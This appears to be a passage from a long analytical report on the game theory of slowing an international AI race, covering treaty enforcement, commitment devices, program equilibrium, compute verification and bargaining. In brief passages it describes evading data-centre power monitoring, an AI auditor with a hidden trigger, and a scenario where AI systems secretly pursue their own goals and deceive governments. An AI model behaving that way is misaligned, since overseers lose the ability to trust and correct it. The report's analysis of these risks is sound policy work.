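At a weight of 0.9, an advisor that cared only about A could recommend starting with Slow even if B would probably race, because A would lose just 1 by trying. Mediators and common knowledge, which couldn't help in the single game, become useful again. This answers the objection well if each side can detect cheating, is patient, and doesn't face a decisive last round.

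### Whether an AI race repeats

Slow detection makes cheating more profitable. If B takes two years to notice that A is racing, A gets 5 twice before the punishment starts, and cooperation needs a weight of at least 0.71. If B takes four years, cooperation needs at least 0.84. Rivals can see when a company releases a new model, but as Williams and Freund note, a model can be dangerous before its release. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* says the industry's reliance on massive computing infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. An agreement might depend on verification, which could shorten the delay.

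Rivals may also be impatient. A company that expects investors to punish it this quarter may give little weight to a race several years away, and so may a politician facing an election. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive said safety concerns would delay its sale. According to Martin, AI stocks fell that week.

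The most serious difficulty is that the game might end. If both sides know which round is the last, they will race in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves them no reason to hold back in the round before, and by the same reasoning they race in every round from the first. People don't usually behave like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they play long games of fixed length much like games of unknown length until the last few rounds. Even a slight doubt about the other side's rationality can make cooperation sensible for a while. But an advisor that could forecast exactly when the contest would end might remove some of the doubt that keeps people cooperating.

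The winner of a race for advanced AI might be able to end the competition for good. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines a world where many people and governments control obedient AI systems that can improve themselves. Whoever first told a system to hide, improve itself and attack would probably win, so the post treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Donald Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. If he is right, the threat of future punishment would do little to deter defection.

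The race game can show how likely a decisive win has to be. Suppose that a side racing alone has a probability w of gaining a permanent lead, after which it gets 5 every year. Otherwise its rival notices and both race from then on. Cooperation under grim trigger now requires

δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/2.

At a weight of 0.9, cooperation fails once w is above about 44 per cent. Above 50 per cent, it fails however patient the governments are. Patience even makes cheating more tempting, because a patient government values a permanent lead more.

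No one knows what w is. Today's AI companies release competing models every few months and often catch up with one another, which looks like a repeated game with a low w. If AI systems start to design their successors, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and both sides can foresee this. An agreement that works now could therefore break down when it matters most. One of Amodei's proposals might help. *The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, reports that he would like governments to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself, though he thinks it would be harder to achieve than a ban on particular dangerous uses. If a speed limit kept small leads from growing, it would lower w and make the rest of the agreement easier to keep.

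### The ozone layer and the climate

Repeated play has a further weakness in large groups. If the ten firms adopt grim trigger, each gets 6 a year while all of them slow down. A firm that cheats gets 9 once and then 0, so a weight of one-third is enough to deter cheating, as long as the other nine carry out their threat to race. But each of the nine would get 0 by racing and 5 by staying slow and letting the cheat race. A firm that expects them to stay slow will cheat.

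In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) finds a similar problem in international agreements, where harsher punishments are usually less believable. He compares the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Sunstein (2019) points out that both kinds of gas stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no country can solve either problem alone. Governments had access to much the same science in both cases, but they acted on it very differently. In *Contrasting approaches*, Benedick (1999) reports that the Montreal Protocol came into force within 15 months and that 168 nations eventually ratified it. Nearly two years after the Kyoto negotiations, 16 nations had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and none was a significant emitter.

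Kyoto struggled even though countries could gain from it. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, estimated that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cheaply. But the countries were in much the same position as the ten firms, because each one that cut its emissions paid the whole cost and received a small part of the benefit. Even sincere promises had failed before. A conference in Toronto in 1988 called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet that target, and none did. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32 per cent.

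Kyoto did little to change these incentives. The United States stayed out. Canada joined and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30 per cent above that target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part, or miss the target again, so the penalty was in effect voluntary.

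The ozone problem was easier to solve than climate change. Losing the ozone layer would harm every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made them were also well placed to sell the replacements. Gradual climate change helps some countries, and stopping it costs far more. Even so, Barrett thinks the ozone treaty made a huge difference. Rich countries paid poorer ones' costs of complying, and the treaty barred members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. The members never had to use this ban. Countries believed the threat because the ban would also protect members by stopping production from moving to places without limits.

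A similar ban would change the ten-firm game. Suppose every firm that slows also refuses to deal with those that don't, and each refusal reduces a racing firm's payoff by 0.5 without reducing the refusing firm's. If two others slow, a racer loses 1 in business but would lose 3 by joining them, so it keeps racing. If seven others slow, it loses 3.5 in business and does better by joining. This is now an assurance game, and an advisor that helped seven or eight firms slow together could bring in the rest.

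The two treaties show that shared scientific advice is compatible with either result, but not how much of the difference came from the design and how much from the easier problem. An AI slowdown currently looks more like Kyoto in its costs. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could account for as much as 2.5 per cent of American output next year, and frontier AI has no cheap substitute ready. As with Kyoto, there is also a fear that production will move elsewhere. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that even Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. The harm resembles that of ozone depletion, since an AI catastrophe could hurt every country, including the one that caused it.

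### Fear of one's own death

Shulman's case for advisors relies on this last point. He thinks leaders facing their own deaths would behave more as they have with nuclear weapons than as they have with the climate. Cutting emissions requires sacrifices now and mostly benefits foreigners and future generations, whereas a leader who prevents a catastrophe at home may save his own life.

The race game gives this argument some support. Suppose again that falling behind is worth 0 to A, and that a catastrophe has a negative value. At q = 0.2, if a catastrophe is worse than −5 for A, then A does better by going Slow whatever B does. This means A must think a catastrophe is further below losing the race than winning it alone is above losing. Many leaders who expected to die in the catastrophe would probably think so, and the prisoner's dilemma would then disappear. At q = 0.01, however, a catastrophe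 would have to be worse than −195, and at q = 0, fear of a catastrophe makes no difference, however strong it is. So an advisor is most likely to change a leader's mind when the danger is large and the leader mainly wants to survive.

Nuclear war is an especially clear case because each side expects the other to retaliate. Launching first against a rival that can strike back is like racing alone with q close to 1. Holding back also requires very little sacrifice from day to day, whereas a government that slows its AI development gives up money and military power for as long as the slowdown lasts. The danger from AI would probably come in smaller steps, each of which might look worth the risk. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds that the nuclear standoff has lasted with only nine participants, and that an AI attack might be easier to prepare in secret.

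Mutual fear did much less to stop the Cold War arms race than to prevent nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war, but each built tens of thousands of warheads. Developing powerful AI is more like building the weapons than firing them. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

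Climate policy isn't a perfect comparison either. Barrett notes that a sudden climate catastrophe, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, would harm most countries, much as losing the ozone layer would. Governments have known about this possibility for decades, but it is uncertain and distant, and leaders haven't acted as if their own lives were at stake. If an AI catastrophe seemed equally remote, they might treat it the same way. Shulman's comparison is more convincing for a danger that leaders expect to face themselves.

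## How advisors could help change the incentives

When q is 0.2, two loyal advisors would both have to recommend Race if Slow and Race were the only choices. But governments and companies can also sign contracts, pay each other and let inspectors in. An advisor that expects both sides to end up with 0.64 when they could have 3 would probably recommend one of these steps, which would change the payoffs for Slow and Race. The objection that a trap is a rational equilibrium applies only to fixed payoffs, and people often change the payoffs.

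*CoopEval* found that such changes can greatly increase cooperation among AI agents. Its six models, each told to maximise its own points, got only 7 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation when they played social dilemmas once with no added rules. They got 59 per cent when they played the same partners repeatedly, 70 per cent with a mediator, and 80 per cent when they could agree on contracts that required payments between them. However, the software carried out every contract automatically, and rivals in a real race would need another way to make their promises binding.

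### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a binding promise to do something if others do it too. Suppose the ten AI firms from the earlier example draw up a contract to slow down. A firm risks nothing by signing, because the contract takes effect only if all ten sign. If the other nine have signed, the tenth gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing. Economists call this an assurance contract. Some crowdfunding sites use the same idea, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

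A single firm that doubts the danger or wants better terms can block the contract for the other nine. The firms could require only eight signatures, but then each would like the contract to take effect without its own signature, so all of them may wait for someone else to sign. If exactly seven others have signed, a firm gets 4 by joining and 0 by refusing. If eight others have signed, it gets 5 by joining and 8 by staying out.

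With only two sides, one commitment can be enough. Suppose A binds itself to copy whatever B does. At q = 0.2, B then gets 3 by going Slow and 0.64 by racing, so it goes Slow. Shops make a similar commitment when they promise to match any competitor's price. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work showing that these clauses can let every seller charge the price a monopolist would, since a rival that cuts its price gains nothing. (The customers, as in the experiment with imaginary firms, are worse off.)

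This works in the race game only if A can see B's move in time to copy it and B believes that A will. Courts can enforce a company's contracts but not a superpower's promises. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures is conditional in the same way, but Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions are met.

Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. Suppose A commits itself to racing unless B goes Slow and pays it 2. B gets 1 if it gives in and 0.64 if it refuses, so it gives in, and A ends up with 5. If both sides commit to such threats before either can give in, they both race. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to handle the arrival of advanced AI. Its paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, warns that commitment tools could start a race to extort others in this way, or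 lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs might be able to make conditional commitments without a court to enforce them. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses a move. In the race game, a player could submit the program "go Slow if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise Race".

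If both sides submit this program, the texts match and both go Slow. If A submits anything else, B's program races, and A gets at most 0.64 at q = 0.2 instead of 3. Neither side gains by changing its program, so going Slow is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem for such programs that doesn't require repeated play. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to submit programs that always race, so they still need to settle on the better equilibrium.

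Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If one programmer adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both programs race. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a sturdier program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates only if it finds one.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other if they search for long enough, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, such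 a proof does exist. An opponent can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it.

Cooper and colleagues study programs that run their opponents' code instead of proving things about it. One design goes Slow immediately 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it runs the rival's program against itself and copies the rival's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first in turn, and so on until one copy goes Slow immediately, which takes about 20 steps on average. All the other copies then go Slow too. Against this design, a program that always raced would average about 0.81 at q = 0.2, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating.

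This would apply to a race between governments only if the code that a rival reads is the code that actually runs, and if reading it reveals what the AI system will do. Current AI systems are neural networks made up of billions of numbers. A computer can easily check that two copies of a network are identical, but nobody can prove how a large network will behave in every situation that matters.

Short programs are easier to reason about. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the top language models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about code in games like these. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of one another's code, partly to avoid the practical difficulties of the exact method. But a model that interprets code approximately can make mistakes, and a deceptive rival would try to cause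 them.

As with Kosoy's self-modifying AIs, the program must also control the move, so the result applies to delegates that nobody can overrule, not to advisors. And each side would have to show its rival the system the rival would most like to steal. Program equilibrium may suit small parts of an agreement better. For example, both sides could read every line of a short program that kept A's spare chips locked as long as inspectors reported that B's were off.

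### Paying the side that holds back

In the race game, a side that goes Slow while its rival races gets nothing, which is much of the reason to race. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a lone racer that avoids catastrophe must give the other side 1.5 of its prize of 5.

| Outcome at q = 0.2 | A's average payoff without the contract | A's average payoff with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both go Slow | 3 | 3 |
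| A races alone | 4 | 2.8 |
| B races alone | 0 | 1.2 |
| Both race | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Slow is now A's best choice whatever B does. If B goes Slow, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2.8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1.2 by going Slow and 0.64 by racing. The same is true for B, so neither side has to trust the other to go Slow. Any payment above 1.25 would have this effect at q = 0.2, but at q = 0 the payment would have to be above 2. If the contract works, neither side races, so neither has to pay.

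The sides have to agree on the payment together. If each side chose its own promise and B had promised 1.5, A could promise just 0.9. B would still do best by going Slow in every case, since if A raced, B would get 0.72 by going Slow and 0.64 by racing. A could therefore race alone and average 3.28. *CoopEval* cites a 2005 proof by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that separate promises of this kind can't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Later researchers have studied contracts that take effect only when every player accepts them.

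An advisor could easily find the right payment, but someone has to make the winner pay it. If A thinks the chance of having to pay the 1.5 is below 83 per cent, racing alone is again worth more than 3 to A. Raising the payment to 2.5 would lower that threshold to 50 per cent, but it would also give the winner a stronger reason not to pay.

Companies can make sure the winner pays what it promised the loser by going to court, or by leaving money with a third party before they start. This is much harder when the prize is military dominance. A government that had just won a permanent lead could refuse to pay what it owed, and a technological lead can't be left with a third party. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced an easier version of the problem, because no country could escape the others' trade ban by winning. Rivals in an AI race might do better to share money or access to AI systems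 every year, so that neither side ever owes the other very much.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Suppose A and B agree to go Slow at q = 0.2, and each threatens to race if it catches the other cheating. A side that cheats gets 4 if it escapes detection, but 0.64 if inspectors catch it in time, because both sides then race. Cheating is therefore worth less than 3 if inspectors catch more than about 30 per cent of cheating in time. At q = 0, they would have to catch more than half. Each side can believe the other's threat because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

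False accusations raise the share of violations that inspectors must catch. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest side one time in ten, and the agreement then collapsed, going Slow would be worth only 2.76. Inspectors would have to catch about 37 per cent of violations for the agreement to hold, so they could still miss most of them.

Most proposals focus on computing hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas large-scale AI development needs physical equipment that others can find, count and restrict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms supply their special memory. With so few suppliers, a treaty could track every new chip from the factory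 or, as a last resort, halt production.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that inspectors in known data centres could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. MIRI is a research institute that expects powerful AI to kill everyone if developers build it under current conditions. MIRI is less confident about security features built into the chips, because well-resourced states could probably defeat the existing ones.

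Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, since most chips that answer users' questions can also train new models. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip. The monitoring software was trained on recordings of permitted work and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, it can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recordings. At the same false alarm rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

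*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether one power meter for an entire data centre can detect AI training. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The best disguise tested went undetected through a full day of monitoring only 13 per cent of the time. In small tests, it also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result. These detection rates are far higher than the race game requires, but they come from a simulated data centre, not a real one.

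A cheat would use a secret data centre rather than an inspected one if it could. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it traced more than three-quarters to their owners. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and compulsory declarations under a treaty would probably reveal many more.

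Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. If three independent checks each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret site, together they would have about a 49 per cent chance, which would be enough at q = 0.2.

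Baker and colleagues think that states could probably evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The other layers need less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Governments would also have to pay for all this. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the US export control agency was struggling in July to do even its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

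### AI negotiators and inspectors

AI systems might eventually do some of this work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to speed up the development of AI tools for negotiating agreements, monitoring treaties and perhaps enforcing parts of them. They point out that one group can often develop a helpful tool alone, while delaying a dangerous one may require everyone to agree.

Forethought's 2026 series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* later described such tools in more detail. In its version of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that learns what the party wants. The delegates communicate through a neutral mediator, which can keep both sides' secrets while it looks for deals that both would accept. The mediator could consider far more possible agreements than human diplomats have time for. But a party may sometimes gain by lying to it, and Forethought's researchers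 don't think current systems are secure enough for very high-stakes negotiations.

They also describe a confidential AI auditor. Two parties agree on the questions it will answer, and it then examines one party's private records. It gives both parties its answers and says how confident it is that it saw everything relevant. The records are then erased from its servers. A government that would never let foreign inspectors read its military research might accept this auditor because it wouldn't retain what it read.

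AI inspectors could also ease a shortage of human inspectors. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a treaty organisation would have trouble hiring and keeping them.

Parts of this already work. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another. The trial relied on confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data hidden even while a program uses it. Harack thinks this is good enough to begin checking commercial AI systems, but wouldn't trust it to protect state secrets from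 the United States or China.

For those, he suggests a data centre that both countries guard. Each country's own computers would record digital fingerprints of everything they did. The country would later bring its data to the shared site, where a computer would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Harack also worked on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

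Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which raises the same problems as trusting an advisor. An AI auditor could contain a hidden trigger that made it overlook one country's violations. A short, fixed test that both countries can read is easier to trust than a large neural network, although it would detect fewer violations. Even a perfect inspector can only report a violation, and the other government must then decide whether to race, impose sanctions or accept an excuse.

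### Two imagined treaties

Kokotajlo and colleagues have imagined in detail how such an agreement might go. Their scenarios are useful for finding gaps in a plan, but they aren't evidence that it would work, because the writers choose what happens. In one ending of "AI 2027" (2025), American and Chinese AI systems help their governments negotiate an end to the arms race. The two countries then build a joint AI to enforce the treaty, and both governments believe it will serve them. But the systems that designed it have goals of their own, and the story ends in human extinction. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's other ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

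A powerful enough enforcer could make the winner pay. But nobody could overrule it, so both governments would have to be right about its goals before they switched it on. If each relied on its own AI to judge those goals, and both AIs were deceiving them, agreeing with each other would give the governments false confidence.

The same group's "Plan A", published in July 2026, leaves enforcement to governments for much longer. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, AI far beyond human ability would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin. The two countries control the supply of chips and audit each other's data centres. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also mentions "Mutually Assured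 Compute Destruction", whose name suggests a threat to the computing power of a country that breaks the deal.

In the race game, Plan A would combine a conditional commitment with verification and a penalty for cheating, which is a sensible way to change the incentives if the parts work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspections of entire AI laboratories already make a slowdown technically possible, and that only political will is missing. That may be true of laboratories that governments declare, but reliable ways to find hidden ones or protect military secrets need more work. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan could fail if research on verification proves harder than expected.

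Other objections are political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain each side would want to keep. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should stay ahead, or who should inspect sites linked to the military. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how to make each country's computing visible but not how the two governments would make decisions together. For example, someone would have to judge whether a strange power-meter reading was a fault or a violation.

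A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement adds that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI much as safety researchers do. Good advisors could help most with that assumption, because it concerns what leaders believe. They could also draft the treaty, calculate the payments and sort through the inspectors' alarms. But legislators would still have to ratify the treaty and pay for the inspectors, and each government would need enough power to punish cheating.

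Work on verification may also have to begin before leaders are convinced, because the stronger methods will take years to develop. A government can fund this research without slowing its own AI programme or trusting its rival, so an advisor loyal only to A could recommend it today. That holds even at q = 0.2, where the advisor would otherwise have to tell A to race.

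## How the parties would divide the gains

Suppose A and B have inspectors they trust and a way to enforce payments, so an agreement to go Slow would hold. At q = 0.2, the two sides would get 6 between them by going Slow, and 0.64 each by racing. If they can pay each other, any division of the 6 that gives each side more than 0.64 is better for both than racing. A could take 5.3 and leave B with 0.7, or the reverse. Equal shares look natural only because the race game puts both sides in the same position. If A had more chips or a six-month lead, its leaders would probably expect more than half, and B's leaders might object that the treaty rewarded A for having raced, so their advisors could agree about every risk and still recommend different terms.

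### Deals that beat fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a settlement would save both of them the cost of fighting. His model treats war as a costly lottery. Two sides dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win all of it with probability p, and fighting would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

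p − a and p + b.

If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and fighting would do 0.1 of damage to each side, then fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. That range is as wide as the damage to both sides combined, so a more destructive conflict leaves more deals that both would accept. Fearon assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over and don't like gambling with it. The same reasoning applies to a race if both sides could save something by stopping.

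The range can disappear if both sides are optimistic. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A expects 0.7 from fighting and won't accept less. B expects 0.4 from fighting, so it will offer A at most 0.6.

| A's estimate of its chance of winning | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will offer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
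| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

A deal becomes possible again once the two estimates are less than 0.2 apart, so advisors could prevent a war even if the governments still disagree somewhat.

Leaders may overestimate their chances of winning a war because they believe their own nationalist rhetoric, or because war is complicated and analysts on each side read the same facts differently. Good advisors could correct both errors, especially if the two sides compared their advisors' reasoning. But Fearon points out that leaders also know things about their own forces that the other side doesn't, and often gain by hiding this information or exaggerating their strength.

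### Information that pays to hide

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had too, but it couldn't correct the Russians' overconfidence. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

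A side may also hide how much it fears a fight. Suppose A and B agree that A would win with probability 0.6, but only B knows what fighting would cost it. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the cost is 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.1. B will accept a demand of just under 0.7 in either case. If A demands just under 0.9, B will accept if its cost is 0.3 and fight if its cost is 0.1. The larger demand is worth more to A on average, about 0.74, so an honest advisor loyal to A would recommend it despite the 40 per cent chance of war.

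B could announce that it would rather fight than give up 0.9, but it would want A to believe this no matter how much it would really lose by fighting. Fearon shows that in such a model A learns nothing from the announcement. In July 1914, Germany's Secretary of State expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings that it would fight had little effect. Leaders can make a warning more convincing by mobilising troops or staking their reputations on it, but these steps can also make war more likely.

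An AI system that never lied could help B only if A knew that it never lied and that B had not withheld the facts from it. Even with a long record of B's behaviour, A might not be able to tell what B intends. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, notes that several models of a rival can fit the same evidence. For example, a government that is bluffing and one that means its threats may act identically until someone tests them.

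A confidential auditor, of the kind that could also check a slowdown, might do better. If fighting would cost B only 0.1, B would want the auditor to confirm it. If B refused the audit, A could infer that the cost was 0.3 and demand 0.9, and B would give in. Either way they would avoid a war. But if B's cost was 0.1 and it refused because it feared for its military secrets, A would wrongly infer that the cost was 0.3.

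### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can prevent good deals whatever procedure the parties use. In their theorem, a buyer and a seller bargain over one item. Each knows its own value for the item, but only the range and probabilities of the other's. The two values are independent, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Both sides care about their average gain, either can walk away, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, if each side reports whatever value serves it best, no procedure can produce a trade in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

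Suppose one AI company wants to pay another to delay a model. The delay's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller could each be anywhere from $0 to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Each company writes down a price in secret. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's demand, they trade at the midpoint. Say the delay is worth $60 million to the buyer and would cost the seller $40 million. In a well-known equilibrium of this game, the buyer offers about $48 million and the seller asks for about $52 million, so they miss a deal that could have left each of them $10 million better off.

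The companies fail in the same way whenever the total gain would be less than $25 million, and therefore miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals. Those are the smallest deals, so the companies still get about 84 per cent of the total gain available. The theorem shows that no other procedure would give them more on average, so a more intelligent mediator couldn't find a better one.

An AI advisor could still help the companies avoid the conditions the theorem assumes. An auditor might verify what a delay would cost, or a government might subsidise the deal. The companies could also bind themselves to a procedure before either knew its own value. If everyone knew that a delay was worth at least $60 million and would cost at most $40 million, a fixed payment of $50 million would always benefit both companies. The gains from ending a very dangerous race might be that obvious. Fearon cites the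 theorem in suggesting that private information is a more serious obstacle when the range of acceptable deals is small.

The chip-trading experiment described earlier resembled this problem because each player's values were private. Groups with AI delegates did somewhat better, though perhaps only by chance. But the chips' values stayed the same, and no player could use one trade to overpower the others later.

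### Promises that a shift in power would undo

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them is about to become stronger. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 every year, and each values a payoff a year away at 0.9 times the same payoff now. A would have a 0.5 chance of winning a war this year and, because of a new AI system, a 0.9 chance from next year on. A war would do each side damage equal to one year's prize, and the winner would keep the prize for good.

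The prize is worth 10 in total, so each side expects 4 from fighting now. Sharing it equally every year would give each side 5. But from next year, B would expect nothing from a war, so A could demand the whole prize and B would have to agree. Even if A gave B everything this year, B would get only 1 in total, so B attacks now, although both sides would prefer the equal split. In Fearon's account, a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

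An advisor to A would foresee this, but that wouldn't make A's promise to keep sharing any more believable. Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes give away or limit the source of its new strength. A might share its best AI systems or put some of its chips under joint control. With these numbers, it would have to keep its future chance of winning below about 0.57, even if B got the whole prize this year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because neither side could trust the other's promises.

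An advantage from striking first can also remove every stable deal. Suppose A's chance of winning, 0.6 in the original example, rises to 0.75 if A attacks first and falls to 0.45 if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A settles for at most 0.55. Fearon thinks such an advantage usually narrows the range of stable deals without eliminating it. In AI, much would depend on whether a surprise attack could disable a rival's data centres.

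Superintelligence may also look like a prize that nobody can share, but Powell (2006) argues that disputes over such prizes are really commitment problems. Rivals could draw lots for the prize, as Mafia families did for construction contracts, according to Fearon. The difficulty would be getting the loser to accept the result, or the winner to keep any promise made to the loser.

### Different ideas of a fair deal

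Rivals who share all their information and keep their promises still have to choose one deal. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues give an example with two possible agreements in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). One would give A a payoff of 4 and B a payoff of 1, and the other would give each side 2. If the two sides insist on different agreements, both get nothing. The agreements could be two systems of inspection, neither of which works unless both governments adopt it.

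A can defend the unequal agreement because it produces the larger total, 5 instead of 4. B can defend the equal one because it does the most for whichever side gets less. Tossing a coin between the two agreements would give A 3 on average and B 1.5, which maximises the product of their average payoffs, another standard the researchers consider. None of these principles favours a side by name. The researchers call it "normative disagreement" when parties use different reasonable principles to choose among deals that would benefit everyone.

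To test whether this causes trouble, they trained simple AI agents by two methods designed to produce cooperation, then paired agents that had learned separately. The agents usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins, where one outcome was plainly cooperative. In two games with unequal agreements like those above, they did somewhat worse with a partner that had learned the same idea of fairness, and much worse with one that had learned a different idea. Some mistook a partner's attempt to reach another fair outcome for cheating and punished it.

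These agents were far simpler than today's language models and couldn't discuss fairness before they played. But discussion wouldn't necessarily lead to agreement, since each side would have a reason to favour the principle that gave it a larger share. The mediators in *CoopEval* greatly increased cooperation among language models, but that result is about the total gain, so we can't infer from it how well a mediator would settle a dispute over shares.

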